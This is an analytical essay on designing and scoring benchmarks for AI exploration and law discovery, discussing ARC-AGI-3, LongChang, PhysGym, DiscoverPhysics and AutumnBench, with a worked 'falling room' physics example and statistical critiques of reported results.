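Random runs alone could not enforce the limit of one win in 10,000 tries. If each try at a level lasts 100 actions, a run of a million actions contains 10,000 tries. A level that random play wins once in 10,000 tries on average would still go unbeaten in 37% of such runs, and a level it wins twice as often would go unbeaten in 14%.

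The map gives a more reliable answer. It is a directed graph in which each node is a distinct state of the game and each arrow is an action leading from one state to another. The program builds the map by following the available actions one by one from the start of a level, merging routes that lead to the same state. A random player's chance of winning from any state is the average of its chances after each possible action, with a win counting as 1 and a loss as 0. If a player must choose correctly among four actions three times in a row, and every wrong choice loses, the chance is 1/4 before the last choice, 1/16 before the second and 1/64 at the start.

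Many levels have too many states to map completely. The program stops at a set limit of time, actions or graph size, but it can still bound the chance of winning. For example, it can count every unexplored branch first as a loss and then as a win. The true chance must lie between the two results.

The developers exempt the easy tutorial levels from the limit on random wins. Random play wins the first level of ls20 about 28 times as often as the limit allows, so that level would fail without the exemption. The exemption has little effect on the score because the first level has the smallest weight.

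A game that nobody could win would pass every check against random play. The developers guard against this by requiring that at least two of ten people complete each game. They paid participants $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game solved, and stopped any attempt after 30 minutes. In total, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Under the two-in-ten rule, as many as eight of the ten people who tried a game may have failed, even though the developers claim that humans can solve 100% of the games.

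### Simple methods that did well

The automatic checks show that random play fails, but not that a systematic search would. Suppose a maze has 20 junctions with four exits each, where one exit leads on and the other three lead back to the start. A random player gets through without a mistake about once in a trillion tries, which gives the maze a difficulty of 40 bits against random play. But a program that remembers which exits it has tried gets through in 650 moves even if it always picks the right exit last.

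Something similar happened with ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. In a 2020 competition with 913 teams, the winning program solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute force, trying combinations of operations from a hand-written library until one fitted the examples. The search was not completely blind, because the library drew on a good deal of human insight into the tasks. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, explain that most tasks in that version needed only one or two steps of reasoning. With a library of 100 operations, there are 10,000 two-step programs, which a computer can check quickly, but ten billion five-step ones. Partly for this reason, the next version, ARC-AGI-2, uses longer chains of steps.

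ARC-AGI-3 had the same problem in its 2025 preview. The winning entry, StochasticGoose, used a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, built a graph of the states it had seen and scored 6.71%. *ARC-AGI-3* describes both as informed searches that explored as much as they could, hoping to hit a winning combination by chance.

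Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, tested how far a program could get by searching, without learning or working out what the game is about. Their program splits each frame into patches of a single colour and ignores the status bar, whose step counter would make every frame look new. In games controlled by clicking, it ranks the patches by how closely their size, shape and colour resemble a button's. It then tries an untested action on a high-ranking patch. If none is left in the current state, it takes the shortest known route to a state that still has one. It moves to lower-ranking patches only when the higher-ranking ones run out.

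In full eight-hour runs, the program completed a median of 30 of the preview's 52 levels, 16 of them in the three private games. In the official evaluation, a bug sometimes made it restart the game over and over, so it completed only 12 private levels, but it still ranked third. The best entry built on a language model, which used GPT-4.1 to write code that played the games, completed five. Random play with the same limit of about 4,000 actions per game completed six.

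GPT-4.1 had only one official run, so the one-level difference between it and random play could easily be noise. The comparison is also weak evidence about newer models. Even so, a tester who saw only that a language model had completed five levels of unfamiliar games might have inferred some understanding, and the random player's result removes most of the support for that conclusion.

The number of actions the graph program took shows that its search was very unlike human play. In a game called vc33, it needed a median of nine actions for the first level but about 69,000 for the sixth. It never got past the second level of ls20, which had too many possible states. Rudakov and colleagues say their method relies on worlds that are fully visible and always respond to an action in the same way. It would therefore do badly in a physics world with hidden forces or noisy readings, but other search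 methods might not.

An older experiment shows that a test on which random play scores poorly can still fail to separate people from a simple algorithm. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) built seven small worlds based on the same theory as Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. The player moved among three to nine cells in each world. Two characters, Good and Evil, also moved around in a repeating pattern, one leaving rewards and the other penalties, and the player had to find out which was which. Random play earned an average of zero.

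Twenty people from a university department averaged 0.237 per move. Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation, averaged 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant. With 20 people, this doesn't prove that the two were equally good, but the test failed to show that the people were more intelligent. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, who do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, thought their tests were probably not general enough.

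The researchers also tuned Q-learning's two settings beforehand, trying 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions each, on random worlds of the same general kind and with episodes of 10,000 steps. If each session was one episode, that is four billion moves of preparation for a test of 350 moves. Under Chollet's definition, this preparation would count against Q-learning, but the reward it earned does not reflect it.

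### A score that penalises search

ARC-AGI-3 deals with search by scoring action efficiency, which compares the number of actions the AI needs with the number a person needs. Every action counts on first contact with the game, whether the player is exploring or carrying out a plan. The score for each level is:

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

- h is the human baseline. The developers rank the people who completed the level by how many actions they took and use the one in the middle. With an even number of people, they use the slower of the middle two, for example the third of four.
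- a is the number of actions the AI took. An uncompleted level scores zero.

A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on, because later levels require more of what the player has learned. The game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The overall result is the average score across all games.

Suppose an AI completes four of five levels and takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on each. Then h / a is 1/2, and each completed level scores (1/2)², or 1/4. The four levels have a combined weight of 10 out of 15, so the game scores 10/15 × 1/4, or 16.7%. Without the squaring, it would score 33.3%. If the AI had matched the human baseline on those four levels, it would have scored 66.7%, the maximum for completing them.

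The scoring penalises blind search severely. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the sixth level of vc33 requires about 50 actions. If that is the same level as in the preview, the graph program's 69,000 actions would score about 0.00005%. In practice, the organisers would stop the run before then, because they limit an AI to five times the human median on each level. An AI that just stays within that limit scores about 4% for the level. Luck on a tutorial level can't contribute much, since the first of five levels carries only one fifteenth of the weight.

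*ARC-AGI-3* describes the cap of 1.15 differently in its formula and its text. The formula caps the ratio h / a before squaring it, so a level can score up to 1.15², or about 132%. The text limits a level's score to 115%. The difference doesn't affect an AI that never beats the human baseline, or one that matches or beats it on every level, which scores 100% either way. It matters when very efficient levels make up for poor ones. An AI that takes half the human number of actions on the first four levels and twice the human number on the fifth would score 96.5% under the formula and 85% under the text. Anyone comparing strong systems would need to know which rule the scoring code follows.

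The worked examples also assume five levels, although the design rules require at least six. With six levels, the AI that completed four at twice the human count would score 11.9% instead of 16.7%.

Action efficiency doesn't count reasoning steps, calculations or tool calls unless they change the state of the game. An AI that has worked out the rules can therefore build its own copy of the game and search there for a solution without losing points. That seems fair, because it had to discover the rules first, and people also plan in their heads. Training isn't counted either, which is another reason to keep the games secret.

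### Baselines for the falling room

A physics trial needs baselines suited to its own task. Suppose that in the falling room the light ball hangs at ten bricks and the heavy ball has a mass of 9, so the correct height for the heavy ball is 3.3 bricks to the nearest tenth, and a person finds it in six drops. If only the ten whole-brick heights were available, and landing together were defined loosely enough for one of them to count as correct, trying them in random order would take five or six drops on average, so blind search would look as efficient as the person. With 100 heights spaced a tenth of a brick apart, it would take about 50 drops on average, and an AI that took 50 would score 1.4% under ARC-AGI-3's formula.

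But a slightly better search defeats this version too. After each drop, the AI can see which ball landed first. If the heavy ball landed late, it was dropped from too high, and if it landed early, it was dropped from too low. A simple program that halves the remaining range of heights after each drop finds the right height in at most seven drops and scores at least 73%. It would have to start again with the next ball because it has learned nothing about how mass affects falling.

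The stricter version of the room, which allows only one attempt with a ball of new mass, blocks this method. A suitable baseline is a program that draws a straight line through earlier results. From heights of 5.0 bricks for a mass of 4 and 3.3 for a mass of 9, it predicts about 0.9 bricks for a mass of 16, where the correct answer is 2.5. A program that fits a power of the mass to the same two results does predict 2.5. The task is fair if the tester counts that fit as discovering the law, but testing more than curve fitting requires a law that such a program can't find.

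## Deciding what to tell the AI and what tools to give it

The falling room tests different abilities depending on what the tester asks for. If the tester asks the AI to make two balls land together, the AI can succeed by adjusting the heights they fall from, without stating a law. If the tester asks how mass affects falling, the AI has to design experiments and state a rule, but it already knows to study mass. If the tester only invites the AI to explore, the AI also has to notice that heavy objects fall oddly and decide this is worth investigating.

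In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) similarly separate answering given questions from coming up with good ones, and argue that developers of language-model agents have concentrated on answering. In their view, an agent can be curious even when a person has chosen the subject, as long as it predicts how the world will respond, picks the experiments it expects to learn most from and keeps what it learns. An AI that overlooks the slow fall of a heavy ball might therefore still investigate it well once someone points it out.

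A task can also reveal that something is odd. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) changes the physics of Angry Birds levels and pairs each altered level with a normal one that needs a different solution. This forces the player to adapt, but noticing the change is trivial because the old solution stops working. To test whether the player notices the change unprompted, the paper suggests levels in which the same solution works with and without it. In the falling room, the tester could ask the AI to drop a heavy ball into a box directly below it. The ball lands in the box whatever its acceleration, so the AI would have no practical reason to mention the slow fall unless it had noticed it.

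An AI cannot notice some changes from its position. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) gives the example of an altered object that looks normal and lies out of reach. LongChang has a milder case, a room where extra braking acts on objects only above 2.5 bricks per second. An AI that pushes everything gently will never see this braking. A tester should therefore count runs in which the change never appeared separately from runs in which it appeared and the AI ignored it.

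### A trial without a task

LongChang, from October 2026, tests noticing more directly than the other benchmarks. It has 14 altered laws. In one room, red balls attract each other. In others, gravity rises and falls by 30% every six seconds, balls swap colours when they touch, or a green ball copies each launch of a red ball 12 seconds later.

Yang and colleagues begin every run with the same request: "Explore freely and report what you learn." They do not mention altered physics. The AI can push, throw, grasp, move or release objects, wait, or mark a place on the floor. On each turn, it writes a note and gives one command. It has up to 100 turns and can stop at any time.

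The AI can also build its own apparatus by specifying shapes, joints and springs. Another model checks each design before the simulator installs it. One explorer built a pendulum to test whether gravity in the room was tilted. Another made a weighing platform and added walls after a ball drifted off it.

At the end, the AI writes a report that cites the turns behind each conclusion. A model judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, then makes two checks:

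- The report is correct if it identifies the altered law, the objects it affects and the conditions that trigger it.
- The report is supported if the recorded experiments justify all its claims at the level of certainty the AI stated.

Only a report that passes both checks counts as a discovery. A careful description of ordinary motion, for example, can be supported yet fail to identify the law.

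OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made discoveries in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models made none. Of Astra's reports, 97.6% were supported but only 19.0% were correct. In the room with attracting red balls, for example, it showed that the balls it had tested attracted each other, but not how the force depended on distance or whether it applied to other red balls. Claude Opus 5 sometimes named the right law but never gave adequate support for it.

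Because the support check covers every claim, it may be harder to pass for AIs that explore longer. The five models that averaged more than 80 turns, including Opus 5, had at most 2.4% of their reports accepted as supported. Astra averaged 39 turns. Run length doesn't explain all the failures, since some models with short runs also scored zero. Scoring each claim separately would show how much of each report was sound.

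### A discovery and a missed clue

In one room, a constant force drives the red ball north, and pushing or throwing any object suspends the force for ten seconds. During one run, Astra was holding the blue ball before a planned collision when the red ball started to move on its own. Astra postponed the collision, measured how long the red ball took to restart after a push, and then checked whether pushing the blue ball also reset the delay. Astra had earlier seen the red ball stop and concluded that no lasting force acted on the ball. It now corrected that conclusion and found the law.

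Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash started from the same position with the same prompt and encountered a similar restart, but it continued with its planned tests. It failed in this run because it did not follow up on the evidence available to it.

Astra could also choose between explanations. In the colour-swapping room, a red ball and a blue ball collided twice, changing colours and then changing back. The balls might have been exchanging colours, or each might have been flipping to the other colour independently. To find out which, Astra collided two red balls. An exchange would leave both red, while flipping would turn both blue. Both stayed red, which fit an exchange.

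This is close to what Amayuelas and colleagues call curious exploration, which they argue current language-model agents don't do. The run is some evidence against that general claim, but it isn't conclusive, because their definition also requires an agent to retain what it learned beyond its context window, the text a model can use at one time.

In the normal control, the judge rejected 36.1% of the 12 models' reports for either claiming an altered law or explaining ordinary physics without enough evidence. DeepSeek-Flash concluded that a decorative grey tile had low friction because a ball travelled further on it after equal pushes. But the ball was moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference.

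A model that outputs little can pass the control easily. Gemini-3.7-Flash passed every time, but it stopped after an average of 11 turns and found no law in any altered room. The control is therefore useful only alongside the discovery rate.

### Guidance, time and apparatus

Yang and colleagues then varied the conditions for Astra, the only model that had made discoveries:

| Condition | Correct | Supported | Discoveries | Average turns |
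|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free exploration | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% | 39.3 |
| Task and clue | 31.0% | 97.6% | 28.6% | 30.9 |
| No apparatus | 4.8% | 100% | 4.8% | 38.7 |
| Limit of 100 turns, separate comparison | 16.7% | 100% | 16.7% | 42.2 |
| Limit of 500 turns, separate comparison | 14.3% | 100% | 14.3% | 41.4 |

In the guided condition, the researchers told Astra that the room might or might not contain rules beyond ordinary physics, asked it to find and verify any that existed, and gave it a clue about the particular room. The discovery rate rose to 28.6%, and discoveries took fewer turns. But the researchers introduced the task, the warning and the clue together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

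Raising the limit to 500 turns didn't help because Astra still stopped after about 40. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether Astra would use the extra turns. To learn whether more experiments would help, a tester would have to require Astra to run a minimum number of them.

When Astra could not build apparatus, its discovery rate fell to 4.8%. The comparison is between having the option to build and not having it, because Astra chose whether to build and had a working device in only 11 of its 45 runs. GLM-5.3 built a working device in every run but discovered nothing.

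In the last variation, Astra itself designed three new rooms, using an error it had corrected during a successful exploration. One replaced the northward force with repulsion between the red and blue balls. Another kept the northward force but switched it off whenever the blue ball was inside a certain square. The third combined the northward force with the delayed copying of launches. Astra made no discoveries in any of them, although all its reports were supported. In the combined room, it recorded that the red ball drifted and the green ball moved intermittently, but didn't find either timing rule.

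The original rooms behind these designs had discovery rates of 33.3% and 66.7%, so the new ones look much harder. However, these rates seem to come from only three runs per room, which would mean nine runs in the new rooms. Even at Astra's overall rate of 16.7%, nine runs would produce no discoveries about 19% of the time. The researchers also started from rooms where Astra had succeeded, which probably makes the originals look easier than they are.

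### How much of the difference could be chance

The percentages in the table correspond to 42 runs per condition, or three in each of the 14 altered rooms. Free exploration produced seven discoveries and guidance produced twelve. The usual test for two proportions goes as follows:

- Combined discovery rate: (7 + 12) / 84 = 0.226
- Standard error of the difference: √(0.226 × 0.774 × (1/42 + 1/42)) = 0.091
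- z = (12/42 − 7/42) / 0.091 ≈ 1.3

Here z is the difference divided by its standard error. If guidance had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 19% of the time, so chance is a reasonable explanation. The data fit anything from a fall of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 30. A tester would need about 190 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 16.7% to 28.6%.

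The effect of apparatus is also uncertain. By an exact test, chance would produce a gap at least as large as seven discoveries to two about 16% of the time. Astra's lead over any one of the other models is more certain, since chance would produce a gap of seven to zero only about 1% of the time. But a model that made no discoveries in 42 runs could still have a true discovery rate as high as about 7%.

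These calculations treat the runs as independent, but they aren't, because the three runs in each room share the same law and starting positions. If a model either always succeeded or always failed in each room, 42 runs would provide no more information about its ability across different laws than 14 runs, one per room.

The evidence that guidance helped is stronger if the five extra discoveries were spread across more rooms. If guidance added one discovery in each of five rooms and made no difference elsewhere, the probability that all five rooms that changed would improve by chance is about 3%. If all five extra discoveries came from two rooms, the probability is 25%. Testers should therefore compare results room by room, and extra runs are more useful in new rooms than in old ones.

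### Inability or a different reading of the request

A low score under free exploration may reflect how a model understood the request more than what it can do. Asking an AI to "explore freely" leaves out that a strange result matters more than a tidy description of the room. Gemini-3.7-Flash's short reports might have been reasonable answers to a casual request.

Other evidence suggests that models bring their own habits to open-ended requests. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran agents for long periods without a task and found recurring patterns across models, including reflection on their own thinking. *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing* (2025) reports that agents could investigate unknown simulated systems without a specific objective and reason "moderately well" about the results, provided the researchers had prompted them to run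 enough experiments.

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, measured the effect of wording more directly. They left complete solutions to computer tasks where agents would come across them, then counted how often the agents opened or used them. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025, on command-line tasks:

| Instruction | Runs in which the agent used the solution |
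|---|---|
| The task alone | 23% |
| Explore the environment first | 29% |
| Explore and investigate every file found | 37% |
| The same, plus a message on finding the solution that asks the agent to reflect on what it has seen | 53% |
| Look for the solution file and run it | 95% |

The agent was clearly able to use the file, and whether it did depended greatly on what the researchers told it. A model judge read the reasoning of agents that had seen a solution but not used it. It found no case in which an agent was suspicious of the solution, and few in which an agent preferred its own approach. Usually, the agent never mentioned the solution or mentioned it and moved on. Using a ready-made answer is easier than investigating a strange force, so the percentages may not carry over to physics. Newer models may also behave differently.

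The guided runs in LongChang suggest that wording is only part of the explanation. Even with an explicit task and a clue, Astra failed to make a discovery in 71% of its runs and rarely established the full law. The researchers didn't give the other 11 models the guided version, so it is unknown whether the same is true of them.

The reporting rules may have lowered scores too. The final report can include only interpretations that the AI already recorded in its notes. This stops a model from inventing a discovery afterwards, but the opening prompt doesn't mention the rule. An AI that worked out the law while writing its report would get no credit for it.

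Training may also make agents poor explorers. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let agents explore household, science and crafting simulations for up to 100 steps without a task. They prepared a list of places, objects and possible actions, and scored each agent by the share it discovered. Agents trained only to complete tasks often stopped early or kept returning to familiar things. A tester could use the same kind of list to record which physical oddities each AI had a chance to see.

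Another difficulty is that Astra competed while also reviewing every contestant's apparatus, including its own, and designing and reviewing the new rooms. Among the models that tried to build, it had the lowest failure rate, 48%. Its designs may have been better, but a reviewer may also be more likely to approve designs that resemble its own. Its dual role gave it no visible advantage in the new rooms, where it discovered nothing.

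The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also comes from OpenAI, and the two OpenAI contestants had the highest rates of supported reports. The judge may have favoured them, or they may have been more skilled. Yang and colleagues used no human graders, so nobody has checked the verdicts against human judgement. They also didn't test people in the rooms, so we don't know how many of these laws a person would find in 100 turns. A fairer version would use a reviewer and a judge from developers whose models aren't being tested, and have people grade a sample of the reports.

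### Controlling what the AI knows

Telling the AI less about the world can also change the test. *PhysGym* measures this with 97 problems based on ordinary physics. In each, the AI sets the input values, sees the result and tries to find the equation that connects them, with a limit of 100 experiments. The researchers remove information in four steps:

- At level 1, the AI gets a full description of the situation, the meaning of each variable and its usual symbol.
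- At level 2, it loses the description of the situation.
- At level 3, it also loses the meanings of the variables.
- At level 4, even the symbols are gone, and the variables have names such as var_1.

At level 1, the AI can in principle derive the answer from known physics without an experiment. By level 4, it has to rely almost entirely on the data. The equations are the same at every level, so the change in score shows how much the AI depends on recognising the problem.

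| Model (all from 2025) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 66.0% | 49.5% | 36.1% | 30.9% |
| o4-mini | 62.9% | 41.2% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.7% | 20.6% | 21.6% | 12.4% |

Gemini-2.5-flash solved 64 problems at level 1, where it had full information, but only 30 when the researchers removed the physical context and left it with almost no information. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance (z ≈ 4.9). Gemini-2.5-flash and o4-mini solved problems with ten or more variables only at level 1.

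In its successful runs, Gemini-2.5-flash used an average of 10.6 experiments at level 1 and 20.6 at level 4. The researchers see this as a shift from recognition to exploration. But the two averages cover different sets of solved problems, so they don't show exactly how much more the model experimented on the same problem.

Descriptions can also help an AI see where to look. One problem asks how light changes the speed of a mirror that is already moving near the speed of light. Without the description, Gemini-2.5-flash used so little light energy relative to the mirror's mass that the speed hardly changed, and it kept returning to the idea that the final speed equals the initial speed. All the models solved this problem only at level 1. At the other levels, they would have seen the effect if they had tried more extreme values.

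*PhysGym* also claims that prior knowledge sometimes hurts, but one of its main examples is weak. In a problem about a charged ball in a rotating tube, Gemini-2.5-flash and o4-mini succeeded only at levels 3 and 4. The researchers say the context made models choose realistic values instead of a wider range. Their example is Gemini-2.5-pro, which gave the formula a coefficient of 3 at level 1 and 3.0072 at level 2. The correct coefficient is 4√(13/23), or about 3.00724, so the second answer was off by about a thousandth of a percent. That looks more like a failure to write the number in exact form than a failure to find the relationship.

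The researchers also found problems that a model solved when given little information but failed when given more. The success rates correspond to one attempt per problem at each level of information, so some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between runs. Repeating each problem several times would show which reversals are real.

### Which conditions to run

The other benchmarks leave less for the AI to decide. In DiscoverPhysics, as *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* describes it, the instructions ask for the laws of motion, and an optional tool fits a proposed law to the data. A tester who wants to separate noticing, investigating and applying should run several requests side by side. In the falling room, they could be:

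| What the tester tells the AI | What a success would show |
|---|---|
| Explore freely and report what you learn. | It noticed the odd fall and investigated it unprompted. |
| The physics here may differ from ordinary physics, or may not. Find and verify any differences. | It can find the law once it knows that there may be one. |
| The same, plus a clue to compare objects of different masses. | It can work out the law once it knows where to look. |
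| After practice with other masses, make balls of mass 1 and 16 land together at the first attempt. | It can apply what it learned to a new case. |

Each request should begin with a fresh copy of the AI, because one that has already received the clue can't go back to exploring without it. For the first three requests, the tester should also run the normal room, so that an AI can't do well by always reporting a strange law. The harness, turn limit and minimum number of experiments should stay the same throughout.

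Tools need a separate comparison because their effects are hard to predict. Apparatus seemed to help Astra, whereas a tool for running code hurt some strong models in NewtonBench. Engländer and colleagues found that adding a file editor made gpt-oss-120b slightly more successful at software tasks but less likely to use the solutions left for it (11.3%, down from 17.4%). The tester could compare tools under the second request only, to keep the number of runs manageable.

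A tester who can run only two conditions should choose the first two requests. LongChang's guided version combined the warning with a clue, so it couldn't show whether Astra would have found more laws if told only that the physics might be unusual.

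## Scoring whether the AI understood the world

A score for the falling room can reward the AI for reaching the goal of making the balls land together, for predicting how a ball it has never dropped will fall, or for explaining the fall by saying that acceleration shrinks with the square root of mass. An AI can reach the goal by trial and error, or predict new cases by fitting a curve to its results, without knowing what causes the pattern.

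ARC-AGI-3's action-efficiency score rewards only reaching the goal. NewtonBench scores equations and predictions, and LongChang requires an explanation that is both correct and supported. DiscoverPhysics scores prediction and explanation separately and requires both for a pass, so its results show how often an AI succeeds at one but fails at the other.

### A formula that predicts without understanding

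Suppose the light ball hangs at ten bricks, and the AI has found the heights from which balls of mass 4, 9 and 16 land together with it. The hidden law gives a height of 10/√m. The AI fits a quadratic instead, which can pass through any three such points:

h = 6.976 − 0.5655m + 0.01786m²

| Mass of the heavy ball | Correct height | Height from the quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (tested) | 5.00 | 5.00 |
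| 6 | 4.08 | 4.23 |
| 9 (tested) | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 12 | 2.89 | 2.76 |
| 16 (tested) | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 25 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 36 | 1.67 | 9.76 |

Between masses of 4 and 16, the quadratic is never wrong by more than 5%. A tester who chose new masses only from that range might conclude that the AI knew the law. But at a mass of 25 the quadratic gives twice the correct height, and at 36 it gives almost six times the correct height. Testers should therefore include cases outside the range the AI explored.

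An AI can make good predictions even outside the range without knowing what the law depends on. If the heavier balls in the room were also larger, a formula based on size would work for all of them. It would fail only when the tester dropped a large, light ball.

### How DiscoverPhysics works

DiscoverPhysics, from May 2026, tells the AI at the start that the laws of its world may differ from ours, but gives no information about the forces or about hidden particles. Wiemann and colleagues normally allow up to 16 rounds of experiments in each of the 22 worlds. A round goes as follows:

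1. The AI chooses where to place test particles, how fast they start, what charges they carry and when to measure them. A charge here is any property that determines how a particle responds to a force, as mass does for gravity.
2. The simulator returns the particles' positions and velocities. It adds random errors to the positions, set at about 5% of the variation in the test particles' positions.
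3. The AI studies the results and plans the next round. It can also propose a law and ask a tool to find the constants that best fit the data so far.

At the end, the AI submits a short explanation in words and a Python function that calculates how particles move. The function may contain up to five adjustable constants, which the scoring program fits to data the AI has already collected. The program then runs the function on new particles and compares the predicted positions with the true ones:

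normalised error = (average squared distance between predicted and true positions) / (variance of the true positions)

The new trajectories contain no noise, so a perfect law would score exactly 0. Always predicting the average position would score about 1. A law passes if its error is below 0.1. Wiemann and colleagues describe this as a 10% error, but the threshold is more lenient than that because the formula squares the distances. A typical miss at the threshold is about 32% of the usual spread in positions (√0.1 ≈ 0.32).

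Claude Opus 4.6 grades the AI's explanation using a rubric that experts wrote for each world. In one world, a force fades exponentially with distance. To get full marks there, the AI must describe this fading, estimate its length scale at between 1 and 4 (the true value is 2), and say which of the two particle properties produces the force and which resists it. An AI that describes an ordinary attraction without the fading gets 4 to 6 points out of 10. To pass, the AI must score at least 9 points (0.9) on the explanation and reach the pass mark for prediction in the same attempt.

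### What the models achieved

Each of 11 models made five attempts at every world. These are the results for the six models with the highest pass rates on a single attempt, except that Qwen3-235B is left out. It scored 1.0% and 4.5%, almost the same as GPT-5.4.

| Model | Average explanation score | Normalised error | Passed on one attempt | Passed within five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
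| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.5 predicted more accurately than Opus 4.7 but passed fewer worlds. On the 11 public worlds, GPT-5.5 met the prediction mark in 35 of 55 runs, and Opus 4.7 met it in 25. Over all 22 worlds, with both marks required, Opus 4.7 passed 11 within five attempts and GPT-5.5 passed eight. This difference is too small to establish that Opus 4.7 is generally better at this kind of discovery.

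*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* reports later results for Claude Sonnet 5 on two of the worlds. With a harness that distils earlier runs into a list of skills and common mistakes, the model's average explanation score rose from 0.52 to 0.85 in a world with an oscillating force, and from 0.58 to 0.92 in one with a ring of particles. The scored runs were new, but if the earlier runs took place in the same two worlds, the list could have included the law itself. The reported scores cover only explanations, so they don't show how many runs would have met both marks.

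### What choosing the experiments adds

Only Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose their own experiments than when the program placed the particles at random. When Wiemann and colleagues varied the number of rounds, Opus 4.7 gained more from extra rounds than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.5 had the better explanations when the limit was two, four or eight rounds, but its explanations and pass rate hardly improved after four, even though its prediction error kept falling. The researchers think GPT-5.5 settled on a law early and then refined the constants without reconsidering the law itself.

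The two models did better with experiments they chose than with randomly placed ones, which is good evidence that they reasoned about what to test next. But random placement is a weak baseline, so beating it doesn't show that their experiments were close to the best available. The open-source models did about as well with random experiments as with their own, which could mean that they chose poor experiments or that they couldn't learn from good ones. A tester could find out which by giving a model the data from another model's experiments. If it then did much better, its own choices were probably the problem.

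Two runs by Opus 4.7 in the oscillating world show how much the length of the measurements can matter. The force there varies as cos(πt/2), so it is zero at t = 1, reversed at t = 2 and back to its starting value at t = 4. In the successful run, the model noticed that velocities were rising and falling, measured over longer times and found the cycle. In the other run, it guessed from early readings that the force was constant in time and fell with distance as 1/r, then measured over even shorter times. The force weakens by only about 1% in the first tenth of a unit of time, so those experiments could hardly have revealed that it was changing.

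### The worlds that defeated the best models

In four of the public worlds, neither of the two leading models met the prediction mark in any run. The hardest worlds had a hidden structure:

- One contains 30 fixed particles of three kinds, two that attract with different strengths and one that repels. All ten runs ended with a law in which every particle had the same strength. In two of them, Opus 4.7 had worked out from its data that the strengths differed, but dismissed this as overfitting.
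- Another contains ten invisible sources of force besides 20 visible ones. No run proposed invisible sources. Opus 4.7 made the visible particles stronger to compensate, and once measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could explain but put it down to noise and chaotic motion. GPT-5.5 invented a central pull or fixed orbits instead.
- A third has an extra dimension, which makes the force follow one law at short distances and another at long ones. An AI that tests only one range sees only one of the laws.

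Wiemann and colleagues blame these failures mainly on too little experimentation, but their own breakdown of the 50 runs that missed the prediction mark doesn't fully support this:

| Main cause of failure | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Mishandled close encounters between particles in the code | 2 | 8 |
| Chose experiments that couldn't separate rival laws | 8 | 1 |
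| Wrote code that didn't match its own reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Ignored warnings from the fitting tool | 2 | 2 |
| Stopped too early or misjudged when to stop | 3 | 0 |

The models most often failed because they never considered the right kind of law, and more data might not have helped with that. Opus 4.7 classified the failures, including its own, so the exact counts may be somewhat inaccurate.

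The breakdown also shows that the prediction score depends partly on programming. In a second classification, 16 of the 50 failures came from a right idea with wrong code. In a world with an ordinary inverse-square force, GPT-5.5 identified the force in four of its five runs but failed because one test sent a particle straight through the centre, where the formula becomes infinite. In one run, its code moved the particle far out of the scene. A tester who looked only at predictions would have concluded that GPT-5.5 didn't know the law.

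### Asking new questions after exploration

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes WorldTest, a way to test understanding without a model judge. The AI first explores a world with no goal or reward, and can reset it at any time. The AI knows what type of question will follow but not the details. The tester then modifies the world so that the AI can answer the question through its actions. Formally, a function τ takes the original world M and randomly drawn details ξ, and returns a changed world M′, a scoring rule R and a time limit H.

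Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds with three types of question each:

- In prediction, the AI watches a recording with parts of the last frames hidden and picks the missing piece from six options.
- In change detection, one rule changes partway through, and the AI has to identify the first moment at which it did. Late answers earn partial credit.
- In planning, the AI has to bring part of the grid into a given state without resetting.

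All three would work in the falling room. The tester could hide the end of a fall and ask where the ball is, restore ordinary gravity midway and ask when gravity changed, or ask the AI to make two new balls land together. An AI that had learned only one successful pair of heights would probably fail the first two.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.9% overall. OpenAI's o3, the best of the five models tested originally, scored 27.5%, and the human baseline was 90.2%. To set that baseline, Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people, collected 20 attempts at each problem and used the score at the 80th percentile. On problems scored as right or wrong, the baseline is therefore full marks if about a quarter of the participants succeed. The researchers wanted to represent people who were making an effort, but their choice makes the gap between humans and models look larger than a comparison with the average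 participant would.

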